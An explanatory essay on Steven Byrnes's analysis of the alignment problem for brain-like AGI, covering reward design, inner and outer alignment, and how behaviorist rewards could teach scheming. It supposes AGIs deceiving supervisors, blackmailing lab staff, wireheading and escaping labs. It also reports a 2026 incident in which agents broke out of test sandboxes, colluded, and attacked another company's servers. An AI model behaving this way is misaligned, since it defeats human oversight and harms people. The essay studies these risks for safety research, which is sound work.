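# Steven Byrnes on the alignment problem for brain-like AGI

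## The post and the AGI design it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects on its own. One way to build it would be to copy the principles by which the human brain learns and plans. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety, calls the result brain-like AGI. In a series of fifteen posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he asks how anyone could use it safely. The tenth post, *The technical alignment problem*, is about how to build such an AGI so that it wants what its designers meant it to want.

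Byrnes's announcement of the 2026 revision, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, divides the series into one post of definitions and background, six on neuroscience, and eight that apply the neuroscience to AGI. The tenth post, the third of those eight, sets out the alignment problem without offering a solution. Byrnes warns near the top that "nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, and neither do I", and he leaves candidate approaches to later posts. He also assumes that alignment makes up most of the technical side of AGI safety, a claim he defends in the eleventh post.

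He published the post around 30 March 2022, a week after the ninth and a week before the eleventh, under the title *The alignment problem*. By July 2024 he had made only small changes, mostly to wording and diagrams. In April 2025 he added a subsection on what he calls behaviorist rewards (explained below) and a note linking his vocabulary to other researchers' terms. He revised the post more heavily in January 2026, when he gave it its present title and moved his definition of alignment from a footnote into the main text. He also added a reply to people who think that large language models (LLMs) have already solved part of the problem, described how researchers currently fix misbehaving agents by trial and error, and rewrote his treatment of AGIs that care about the distant future. The order of the argument did not change.

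### One thought, step by step

In the sixth post, *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes describes what he thinks happens in the brain after someone at a desk has the idea of walking to a café for cake. He applies the same design to AGI.

The idea comes from the Thought Generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex. It builds thoughts from concepts in a learned model of the world. It can produce a vast range of thoughts, but the senses limit that range. A person at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but can't ordinarily think that they are doing it right now.

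The Thought Assessors then score the thought. Byrnes supposes there are hundreds or thousands of these, each a learned predictor of one signal in the brain's hardwired circuitry. One might predict a sweet taste and another the release of cortisol, a stress hormone, and both can work from the thought alone, before the person has left the chair. The most important is the value function, whose output is a guess at the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad the plan is, all things considered.

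The scores go to the Steering Subsystem, which in the brain is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It has no access to the concept of a café, because the genome builds it and can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will represent cafés. But a hardwired circuit can use a score that means "sweet taste likely soon." The scores therefore translate an enormous set of learned concepts into a small, fixed set of signals.

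The Steering Subsystem sets the actual valence using the scores and its own information about pain, hunger and the like. It can copy the value function's guess, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, or replace it with a different value, which he calls override mode. One example of an override is the Dead Sea Salt Experiment, in which rats had learned to dread a squirt of intensely salty water and then became short of salt. The learned guess was still "bad", but Byrnes's interpretation is that the Steering Subsystem overrode it because a salty taste was predicted and the body needed salt.

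If the valence is positive, the thought stays, begins to control the muscles and leads to follow-up thoughts. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and the Thought Generator produces another, such as going to the gym. On this account, much of what we call deciding is trying one thought after another until one has positive valence.

Eating the cake then gives the Steering Subsystem direct evidence from the tongue, so it overrides the guess with a high valence. A programmer would call this override the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the value function so that its next guess about cafés will be closer to the actual outcome. Byrnes compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction using the rewards and predictions that follow it. The Thought Generator also learns to produce thoughts that score higher.

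This design is a kind of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to act in ways that get it more of a numerical reward. Specialists would call it model-based, because the system plans with a model of the world, and actor-critic, because one part proposes and another evaluates. Byrnes adds that the brain's version is odd enough that it probably wouldn't meet the textbook definitions of those terms.

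### What programmers write and what the AGI learns

In an AGI of this kind, programmers would write the learning algorithms and the Steering Subsystem. The most important part of the Steering Subsystem is the reward function, the code that scores how well things are going for the AGI. Its biological counterpart is the set of innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. The learning algorithms, not the programmers, would produce every concept in the world-model and every like and dislike in the value function.

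Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its learning rules and architecture are innate but its adjustable parameters start out random, so that its early output is useless to the animal. Rewards then shape it. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way. He suggests that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex run vaguely similar algorithms, and that they end up doing such different things partly because the squirrel's brainstem sends a reward for burying nuts.

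AGI programmers could choose rewards that no animal has ever had, such as Byrnes's examples of a drive to increase a company's bank balance and a drive to invent a better solar cell. A drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants would also be a good candidate, but nobody knows how to write one. The AGI would lack human social instincts, such as those behind guilt and compassion, unless somebody worked out how they function and persuaded developers to include them. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AGI to have radically non-human motives by default, even if its learning algorithms closely resemble ours.

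LLM developers train a model and then release it with its parameters fixed. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep learning for as long as it is in use, as a brain does, so a value function that passed inspection could be different six months later.

### How secure the neuroscience is

All of this is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes labels the sixth post "things that I believe right now" and remarks that neuroscience never has a consensus. In the 2026 announcement, he gives a rough summary, which he calls caricatured, of opinion on learning from scratch. He thinks the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorists Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George probably agree with him. He lists as opponents most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who hold that evolution gave the cortex built-in modules.

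Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* is more favourable and calls the two-subsystem picture "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". The praise is not fully independent, however, because in 2016 the essay's author had proposed the related idea that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

The tenth post probably depends less on Byrnes being right about the brain than it seems to. In *"Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" series just finished* (May 2022), he wrote that the features of brain-like AGI that matter for safety would largely be those of actor-critic, model-based RL. Any AGI with a hand-written reward function and a value function learned from it would run into the difficulties he describes, even if he was wrong about the hypothalamus. A system that got its abilities in a quite different way might not. Byrnes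 puts LLMs in that category because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text.

### What counts as aligned

Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as the challenge of building an AGI that really has the motivations its designers had in mind, whatever those were. Many researchers build a particular answer into the word, and he lists three common ones:

- At every moment, the AGI's aim is whatever its human supervisor would like its aim to be at that moment. Byrnes calls this "the Paul Christiano version of corrigibility", after the alignment researcher.
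- The AGI shares its supervisor's values. His name for this is ambitious value learning.
- The AGI shares the collective values of humanity, an aim known as Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

Byrnes stays neutral because he thinks the question of which motivation designers should aim for is still open. Someone might build an AGI that just wants to design a better solar cell, without taking over the world to do it. That AGI wouldn't share anyone's values or particularly care what its supervisor wanted. Byrnes still wants to call it aligned, because it has the motivation its designers intended.

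Byrnes's definition of alignment is neutral about which goals an AGI's makers choose. He accepts that if maniacs set out to build an AGI that wanted to kill everyone, and succeeded, they would have solved the technical alignment problem. He treats the choice of goals as a separate problem outside the series. He also separates alignment from safety, since an AGI that its makers had sealed off from the world might be safe without being aligned.

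The definition assumes that the designers have a definite intention. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that the intention may be vague or even incoherent, and calls this a serious issue, but does not pursue it. For convenience, he imagines a single programmer with an idea in mind, but says the intention could also come from a committee or a 700-page philosophy book on how an AGI should behave.

### Outer and inner alignment

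Byrnes uses two terms for what has to go right between the designer's intentions and the AGI's behaviour. Outer alignment is agreement between the designer's intentions and the reward function, so that the code gives higher rewards when the AGI is doing what the designer wanted and lower rewards when it isn't. Inner alignment is agreement between the reward function and the learned value function, so that whenever the AGI considers a plan, the value function's estimate matches the reward the plan would actually bring.

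In the solar-cell project, the programmers might reward the AGI for high readings on a test instrument. If tampering with the instrument also produces high readings, the reward function rewards tampering, which is a failure of outer alignment. Even with a flawless reward function, the AGI could come to like something that merely coincided with past rewards, such as one engineer's approval, which is a failure of inner alignment. Other researchers call the first kind of failure specification gaming and the second goal misgeneralization, and Byrnes treats these terms as near-synonyms of his own.

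When both agreements hold, he calls the result intent alignment. The AGI thinks of a plan, and the value function rates it by the reward it would bring. That reward depends on whether the plan fits the designer's intention, so the AGI keeps plans that fit and drops those that don't. A clever scheme to seize power would get a low valence as soon as the AGI thought of it, assuming the designers didn't want the AGI to seize power. Intent alignment concerns what the AGI is trying to do, and doesn't guarantee that the AGI will succeed or that the designers chose well.

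Byrnes borrowed both terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and readers who already know the terms can easily misread him. In that paper, an outer search process, such as gradient descent (the usual way of training neural networks), finds an entire agent that has goals and does its own planning. The standard comparison is with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced humans, who want many other things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people will not build AGI this way. He expects them to design the learning algorithm by hand, as they do in machine learning today, and to use automated search only to tune some of the settings. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the programmers' source code, and one human lifetime to one training run.

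| | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| What people write | A search process and the objective it selects for | The learning algorithms and the reward function |
| What emerges automatically | A whole agent, including its way of learning and planning | The world-model and the value function |
| Outer alignment | The search objective matches the designer's intentions | The reward function matches the designer's intentions |
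| Inner alignment | The agent's own goals match the search objective | The value function matches the reward function |
| Human parallel for an inner failure | Evolution selects for having children, and people use contraception | A person wants something that won't satisfy their innate drives |

In the 2022 text, Byrnes admitted that his usage hadn't caught on much and told readers to assume that anyone else writing about inner and outer alignment meant the terms in the 2019 sense. He has since removed that remark. He still thinks he was right to reuse the terms, because the two usages are more alike than different.

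### Behaviorist rewards

Most of the post assumes, for simplicity, that the AGI's reward function is what Byrnes calls "behaviorist", meaning that it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and not on what the AI is thinking. The name alludes to the school of psychology that, in caricature, refused to discuss anything except visible behaviour. Almost every reward in the RL literature is behaviorist, including those for winning at chess or keeping a pole balanced, and the standard mathematical frameworks for RL allow no other kind.

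Curiosity is one of the exceptions, because a reward for novelty depends on what the agent already knows. Programmers would create another if they raised or lowered the reward based on the findings of an interpretability tool, which is software that reads the AGI's internal workings.

Byrnes assumes behaviorist rewards here because they are so common, though he now believes that they always lead to badly misaligned AGI. The assumption also departs from his model of the brain, in which an animal's thoughts affect its rewards. In the salt-deprived rats, for example, a predicted taste helped change the verdict on the plan. The boundary between outer and inner alignment can blur in such a system, because some of the learned predictors help produce the reward that the value function is supposed to match.

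## Writing a reward function that matches the designer's intentions

Someone has to express the designers' intended goals as code that computes a number before a brain-like AGI can have those goals. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do this for the goals people would most like an AGI to have.

### Goodhart's Law

Any such code has to replace the intention with something a computer can measure. Under Goodhart's Law, optimising a measure hard produces plenty of whatever the measure captures, at the expense of everything it leaves out. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a Soviet shoe factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. AI researchers keep running into the same problem. One trained a program to play Tetris, and it learned to avoid losing by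 pausing the game forever.

Byrnes argues that programmers can't forbid loopholes and still allow clever solutions, because no principled line separates the two. In both cases, the AI has met the specification in a way its programmer hadn't thought of. Whether the programmer likes the result depends on preferences that the specification left out. People want AGI because it could find solutions they would not have found themselves, and the same search will also find loopholes. Programmers can patch each loophole as they discover it, as long as they can still switch the system off and try again.

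### Understanding a goal and adopting it

Byrnes thinks that a real AGI, unlike a Tetris program, would be clever enough to know what its programmers meant, but that this doesn't help. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens land and prove that they created humanity. They explain that humans were supposed to eat their children, and ask everyone to line up for a gene that will correct the mistake. We would understand what the aliens intended, but we would still fight them.

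*Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes's longest treatment of why he expects alignment to be hard, gives an everyday example. Someone sees Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that people in the queue get ice cream. The observer now knows how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already like it. Byrnes thinks we find this hard to accept because most people have social instincts that make them want to fit in, so watching others changes what they want as well as what they know. An AGI without those instincts would learn what its designers want, but that knowledge alone wouldn't make it want the same things.

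To reward the AGI for doing what its designers mean, someone has to write "do what we mean" as code that a computer executes literally, and that code needs a measure of success, like any other reward function. Byrnes thinks an AGI with that motivation is probably possible. If we already had one, we could tell it to adopt our goals, but we would have to build the first one without that help.

One candidate measure is a reward button, which the supervisor presses whenever the AGI has done what she meant. The code then counts button presses, which an AGI could get by torturing the supervisor until she presses the button. In *Reward Function Design*, a collection of excerpts from his posts, Byrnes imagines an AGI that kidnaps people's families to make them give it good feedback. Less violent methods, such as deceiving the supervisor, would also work.

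### From a book of ethics to "+1 for winning"

Even if the designers had a 700-page philosophy book that fully described how they wanted an AGI to act, Byrnes says that nobody has a clue how to turn it into code that outputs a reward. The book would use words like "harm" and "consent", but the reward code has to work from things programmers can specify in advance, such as sensor readings or button presses. The AGI may eventually form excellent concepts of harm and consent, but programmers can't specify beforehand where those concepts will be in its world-model, just as the genome can't specify where the concept of a café will be in a person's. Reading the book would let the AGI understand its contents but wouldn't make it want to follow them.

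Researchers have therefore looked for objectives that seem safe, good enough and possible to code, even if they are not quite what anyone wants. Byrnes's main example is AI safety via debate, a proposal to train an AI to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a judge. He admits that this looks absurd at first, because it means building an AGI to argue for the wrong answer. The proposal is attractive because a programmer can use the judge's verdict to write "+1 for winning", whereas writing "+1 for telling me the right answer" would require already having the right answer.

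Programmers could reward right answers on questions they can check, and hope that the AGI stays truthful on the rest. But on the questions they can check, an AGI that gives the right answer would earn the same rewards as one that gives whatever answer the questioner will believe. Researchers call the problem of getting the first kind of AGI "eliciting latent knowledge", and they haven't solved it.

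Supporters of debate hope that the side arguing for the truth will tend to win and that the two copies will keep each other in check. Byrnes calls the second hope rather dubious, because one copy might find a way to hack the other during a debate, or the two might cooperate to hack the judge so that both collect the reward. Even a perfectly scored debate might not produce an AGI that is trying to win debates, because the learned value function may differ from the reward. The hacking worries apply mainly to debaters skilled enough to break into computer systems, so they are weaker objections to using debate to train less capable AI.

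### Learning the reward from people

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of proposals in which an AI learns a person's goals and values by observing and interacting with them, so that programmers would not have to write those goals and values down. Byrnes objects that CIRL describes how an AGI should behave but supplies no reward function that would make it behave that way. To code CIRL for a brain-like AGI, programmers would have to find "this human" and "what she wants" among the AGI's learned, unlabelled concepts, which is the same difficulty that stopped them from coding the ethics book.

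Even when an AI can identify the person and record her choices, those choices may mislead it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that mistakes her means for her end would just cook more vegetables.

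To see how much damage this mistake can do, they build a world with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- In the terminal state, the agent collects a large reward $M$ and then goes back to the common state.

The best policy is always to move on. A round trip takes $1/\varepsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward is right everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it is 5 (a twentieth of $M$), then under the learned reward a round trip earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step,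 the worst possible result in this world.

The general result uses the idea of a state's value, $V_*$, which is roughly how much reward one can expect from that state onwards under the best policy. A learned reward mixes up means and ends to degree $\beta$ if, apart from scaling and a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the three-state world, any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, produces the worst outcome once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

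They also show how the mixing could arise. A common way to learn rewards is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. This assumes that people compare only the rewards within each stretch, but people also consider where each stretch leads. If they do so when comparing two single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward will be $V_*$, up to a constant, instead of $r$, even with unlimited data. In the three-state world, an agent trained on that reward ends up with −1 per step whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is about 1.01 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

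The theorem about slight mixing covers only this toy world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their formula. They think the same problem will arise in any setting where rewarding states are hard to revisit and states that are only promising are easy to stay in. Their result supports Byrnes's pessimism without relying on his assumptions. Nobody in the example lies, tampers or threatens anyone, and the human's choices are sensible.

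In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), LLM developers already train a classifier on human judgements of good and bad outputs and use its scores as the reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that such a classifier wouldn't be enough for brain-like AGI. He says RLHF works because it only nudges a model that is already competent, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. If developers optimize harder for the classifier's scores, the model finds strange outputs that score highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over.

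That failure is harmless because the model gets stupider as it exploits the classifier. A brain-like AGI would have to get all its competence from RL, so gentle training would leave it unable to do much. Byrnes expects that strong training against a flawed classifier would produce a capable agent pursuing some strange goal. This depends on RL algorithms much more powerful than those he was describing in 2025, but brain-like AGI already presupposes such algorithms.

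### The curiosity drive

Programmers may also have to add rewards for things they don't ultimately want. Byrnes thinks an AGI may need an innate curiosity drive, which rewards it for finding things out, to become powerful. But an AGI that values discovery as an end in itself may pursue it even when that harms people. His deliberately silly example is an AGI so fascinated by patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity to make room for supercomputers that calculate more digits.

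He considers this less serious than the other problems because programmers can probably remove the drive later. An intelligent enough AGI can seek out information because it is useful, and switching off the drive should eventually make the AGI more capable. The hard part is deciding when to switch it off. If programmers do it too early, the AGI may never become capable, and if they wait too long, it may already be dangerous. The usual way to choose the timing would be to train many versions that lose the drive at different points and compare them. Some of those versions might try to deceive the testers or escape from the test, and Byrnes says he has no great answer to that.

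### The objection from language models

Many people who work with LLMs think the worry about literal-minded AI is out of date. When asked to remove the memory leaks from a file, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does not usually return an empty file, even though an empty file has no leaks. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues more broadly that certain earlier concerns don't apply to LLMs. Its author has become more optimistic over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them.

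In a reply he added to the tenth post in January 2026, Byrnes grants that LLMs mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, with lapses, and attributes this to how they learn. In pretraining, an LLM that sees the letter "a" come next in a text learns to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. He says nothing like this happens in a brain. A person who hears a sentence learns to predict sounds, but imitates the speaker only if they want to. He points out that someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they despise does. LLMs pick up the ordinary human way of reading a request from human text, but brain-like AGI would not acquire it this way.

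In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimated that 99% of LLM competence comes from imitation, and supported this with admittedly made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human or AI feedback to 1%, and RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a computer can check, to 30%. On these figures, pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95%, which is below his 99% but still nearly all of the improvement.

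In the January reply, Byrnes adds that learning by imitation also limits LLMs, because they can't figure things out beyond what humans already know the way human societies can. In his view, anyone who wants that ability will have to give up the training method that makes LLMs well behaved.

The claim about discovery is the weaker half of this reply. *Foom & Doom 2* describes human progress as a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them indefinitely, and says that the public models of 2025 could not do all of this to any significant degree. But an LLM doesn't have to do all of it alone. In formal mathematics, software can check its proofs and a growing file can store the proved lemmas for it to build on, so an LLM with those aids could go well beyond what any human has proved. This approach doesn't work in fields where no software can separate good ideas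 from bad ones.

The implications of such an ability for alignment would depend on whether it came mostly from RL or from imitation. Byrnes's hypothetical example is little help in deciding, because its pretrained model already finds the proof once in a thousand attempts, and a truly new result might start from much lower odds. If the ability came mostly from RL, the objection from LLMs would be much weaker. Byrnes says in *Reward Function Design* that his argument about scheming would apply equally to future LLMs that got nearly all their competence from RL rather than pretraining. He also suspects that RLVR makes models more willing to cheat, partly because heavy users reported more lying and cheating from models trained with it. If the ability came mostly from imitation, combined with a lot of search, then imitation could achieve more than he allowed, and the drawback he describes would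 be smaller.

In a post of 24 July 2026, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes still held that LLMs get their abilities mainly from imitation. One reader summarizes the post as arguing that a model learns something from every token (a word or piece of a word) through imitation, but needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new through RL. On this view, RLVR may mostly make a model better at choosing when to use reasoning strategies it already has. If that is right, the LLMs of mid-2026 did not yet meet Byrnes's condition for applying the argument about scheming to them.

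Byrnes (2026) says in his 4 December review of the year, *My AGI safety research*, that his main threat model has not changed since 2019. He still holds that the brain's main learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He copied this background passage from the previous year's review with minor updates.

### A small set of wants

Events of July 2026 also weaken the claim that LLMs reliably do what people mean. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes them in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each in a supposedly sealed environment. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Before running code there, one agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It resumed work after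 another agent urged it to keep going.

Zador says that a system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes what it does. By that test, most of these LLM agents knew their actions were harmful but didn't care. Byrnes makes the same distinction between understanding a goal and adopting it.

Zador's remedy is to learn from biological brains, in which a small set of wants, such as hunger, durably controls a much larger cognitive system. This is close to Byrnes's picture of a compact Steering Subsystem that governs a large learned cortex, and it gives some reason to think that such an arrangement can last. It leaves open which wants to install, and an AGI that wanted its reward button pressed would be no safer if that want were durable.

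Byrnes thinks that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code, and he is trying to work out what those lines would be. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that trying to apply his neuroscience to alignment that year had been like wading through waist-deep mud.

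## How the learned value function departs from what was intended

Even if its programmers were happy with the reward function, a brain-like AGI would choose its plans using its value function, which learns from rewards what is good and bad. Byrnes argues that no history of rewards can determine what the AGI will come to want.

### Many value functions fit the same rewards

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that many different value functions can fit every reward an AGI has received so far and still differ on plans it hasn't tried. A function that assigns value to reward itself fits any history. He also notes that a penalty for lying looks just like a penalty for getting caught lying. That remark was already in the 2022 text, and he built a much longer argument on it in 2025.

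The ambiguity matters most when the AGI has a new idea. People want AGI largely for its new ideas, which are also the ones it is most likely to misjudge. It might think of a new invention, or of killing its operator, without having received a reward for anything similar. The value function then has to match pieces of the new thought to pieces of old ones. Byrnes's example in the comments is a stethoscope with a built-in laser vibrometer, whose value would come more or less mechanically from the values of its familiar parts.

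Mistakes in the value function often correct themselves, because the AGI carries out a plan it overvalued, gets less reward than expected and updates the function. But as Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design*, this correction comes too late if the AGI's plan was to copy itself out of the lab or edit the reward function.

The standard form of the temporal-difference update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

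Here $s$ is the AGI's current situation or thought, $V(s)$ is its estimated value, $r$ is the reward that follows, and $s'$ is the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expression in brackets is the surprise, which is the reward the AGI got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each surprise moves the estimate.

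Suppose a supervisor gives a reward of −5 (an invented number) for every lie she catches, and at first she catches them all. The value of lying settles at −5. "Lying is bad", "getting caught is bad" and "reward is good" all fit this history equally well.

Then the AGI starts to get away with some lies, and each of these earns +2 because it makes the AGI's work look better than it is. Let $s$ be the thought "a lie I will get away with", with a starting value of −5 carried over from the earlier lies. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and no later reward follows, the first uncaught lie moves the value to $-5 + 0.1 \times (2 + 5) = -4.3$. After $n$ such lies it is

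$$V_n = 2 - 7(0.9)^n.$$

The value is about −0.20 after eleven lies and +0.02 after twelve. From then on, the AGI likes the idea of a lie it will get away with, and the value keeps rising towards 2.

The result depends on the AGI having separate concepts for the two kinds of lie. If a single concept covers both and the supervisor catches a fraction $p$ of all lies, the value of lying settles around $2 - 7p$, which is negative if she catches more than about 29% of them. An AGI that couldn't predict its supervisor might therefore stay honest under the same rewards that would lead a cleverer one to deceive her, so good behaviour from the weaker system would be poor evidence that the stronger one would behave well.

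### From uncaught lies to scheming

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes generalizes this argument, arguing that behaviorist rewards, which ignore what the AI is thinking, will eventually motivate it to scheme. By scheming he means pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible, such as taking over the world, even if no such chance ever comes.

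Byrnes's short version of the argument is that RL tends to produce systems that score highly, and a copy of the AI loose on the internet with money and power would help it score highly on almost anything. The copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters if the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the lab's staff into setting the reward to its maximum if the AI wanted reward for its own sake. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't airtight, since RL algorithms don't generally find the best possible strategy.

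The longer version describes how the motivation could grow. The AGI breaks rules in small ways, the reward function misses some of the violations, and the AGI learns that breaking rules unnoticed is good. The invented example doesn't explain how this starts, because an AGI that values lying at −5 would not choose to tell twelve lies. Byrnes thinks it starts with borderline cases. Leaving out something barely worth mentioning gradually turns into being hard to follow, and then into covering one's tracks. Flattery turns into manipulation in the same way.

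It is less clear that a liking for small deceptions would grow into a wish to seize power. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that training rewards an AI for what it did over some limited period, so power-seeking should appeal to it only if it brings reward within that period. Byrnes replied that human planning has no such limit, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan. This is a good reason to think wants can extend far beyond the experiences that formed them, but it doesn't show that a liking for small deceptions would.

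### Punishment, simplicity and better oversight

Byrnes argues that catching and punishing misbehavior won't reliably teach an AI to follow the rules, even with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to break them. An AI can learn rules only by sometimes breaking them, and nobody will catch every subtle violation. The rewards will therefore consistently support "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" and only sometimes support "follow the rules".

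He also thinks an AI that fell for a honeypot would learn to watch for traps, rather than stop wanting what the honeypot seemed to offer. Someone who buys a bad scone still believes good scones exist, and inspects the next one more carefully. A prisoner whose escape attempts have all been harshly punished would still leave if a riot killed the guards and a bus stood waiting outside the open door. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check, but not as the main way to make an AI trustworthy.

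However, the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and the customer already liked scones. These examples make it plausible that punishment won't remove an existing want. The argument that training would create the want depends on the offences nobody catches.

Byrnes also doubts that an AGI would learn "don't lie" rather than "don't lie unless you won't get caught" just because the first rule is simpler. He points out that the value function of MuZero, a game-playing program, can learn conditional rules, such as that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity could decide between the rules if there were no evidence either way, but this AGI would have seen that some lies are rewarded. In the invented example, "lying is bad" stops fitting the rewards as soon as one lie earns +2.

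Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that the reward function could get smarter alongside the AI in training. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano meant, but takes him to be proposing AI assistants that catch sneaky behaviour. Byrnes objected that the assistants would be imperfect. Shah answered that they only had to be good enough that the AI couldn't systematically exploit them, and complained that Byrnes was treating hostile AIs as flawless and helpful ones as full of weaknesses. Shah also suggested starting with a human overseer, who isn't scheming, and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next.

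Byrnes rewrote this part of the post in response. He now grants that assistants might keep an AI about as powerful as they are from moving very far from small violations to large ones. But he still thinks they would fail to stop it from wanting to escape if it knew it could get away with escaping. His analogy is a child who enjoys climbing play structures and trees, and then decides he would like to go to outer space. It is trivial to stop the child from commandeering a rocket, but to stop him from wanting to go, someone would have to make sure he never got a thrill from being high up.

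The invented numbers help show where Shah and Byrnes disagree. If the AGI thinks a lie has probability $q$ of being discovered, its expected reward is $2 - 7q$, so the lie is attractive only when $q$ is below two-sevenths. Assistants that kept $q$ above that level for every available lie would make all of them unattractive, as Shah hopes. Byrnes worries about the AGI's attitude to a lie with $q = 0$. But if the AGI could never tell in advance which lies were safe, training would have given it little direct reason to like safe lies as a category. Whether it liked them would depend on its guess about an untried case, and such guesses are hard to predict.

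Byrnes places his hope in non-behaviorist rewards, which also depend on what the AI is thinking. One commenter asked whether the argument against behaviorist rewards would also defeat any imperfect version of these, since an AI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to fool an outside judge. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the argument applies perfectly well to some non-behaviorist rewards, such as curiosity, and that he hoped to write about how, "and if", it breaks down for others. In the post, he lists this open question as the main unsatisfying aspect, and he develops the case against behaviorist rewards much more than any case for the alternative.

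### Credit for the wrong cause

The value function can also go wrong because the AGI misunderstands what caused a reward. In credit assignment, a reward changes the value of the concepts that the AGI thinks caused it. Byrnes imagines that Tessa punches him in the stomach. He would normally become a little jumpy around Tessa, but if he mistook her for her identical twin, Jessa, he would become jumpy around Jessa instead. He thinks human superstitions arise in a similar way.

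More data would help with a mistake like that, because the AGI could learn to tell the twins apart. It helps less when the AGI has no concept that matches what the reward function is tracking. Credit can go only to concepts already in the world-model, and early in training there are none. Suppose programmers reward an AGI for getting a patient's informed consent before it has a concept of being informed. Its nearest concept might be "the patient said yes", and it would start to value that. It could later form an excellent concept of informed consent and still assign it no particular value.

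Byrnes adds that an AGI capable of reflecting on its own motives might cause such failures deliberately.

### The wireheading dilemma

Wireheading means seeking the reward signal itself, for example by hacking the code that produces it. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. Byrnes thinks a wireheading AGI would be dangerous, although it might sound as harmless as someone on a drug high. Before it started wireheading, the AGI would realize that people were likely to notice and switch it off, so it would have a reason to stop them first.

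Aiming for inner alignment creates a dilemma. If the value function predicted rewards perfectly, it would assign an enormous value to hacking the Steering Subsystem, and the AGI would do it. If the value function didn't predict rewards perfectly, the AGI would be misaligned by the definition of inner alignment.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes someone who avoids a highly addictive drug because they don't want to get addicted. Their innate reward function would score the drug highly, but their learned value function scores it low, and the value function determines what they do. Technically this is an inner alignment failure, though the person sees avoiding the drug as sensible.

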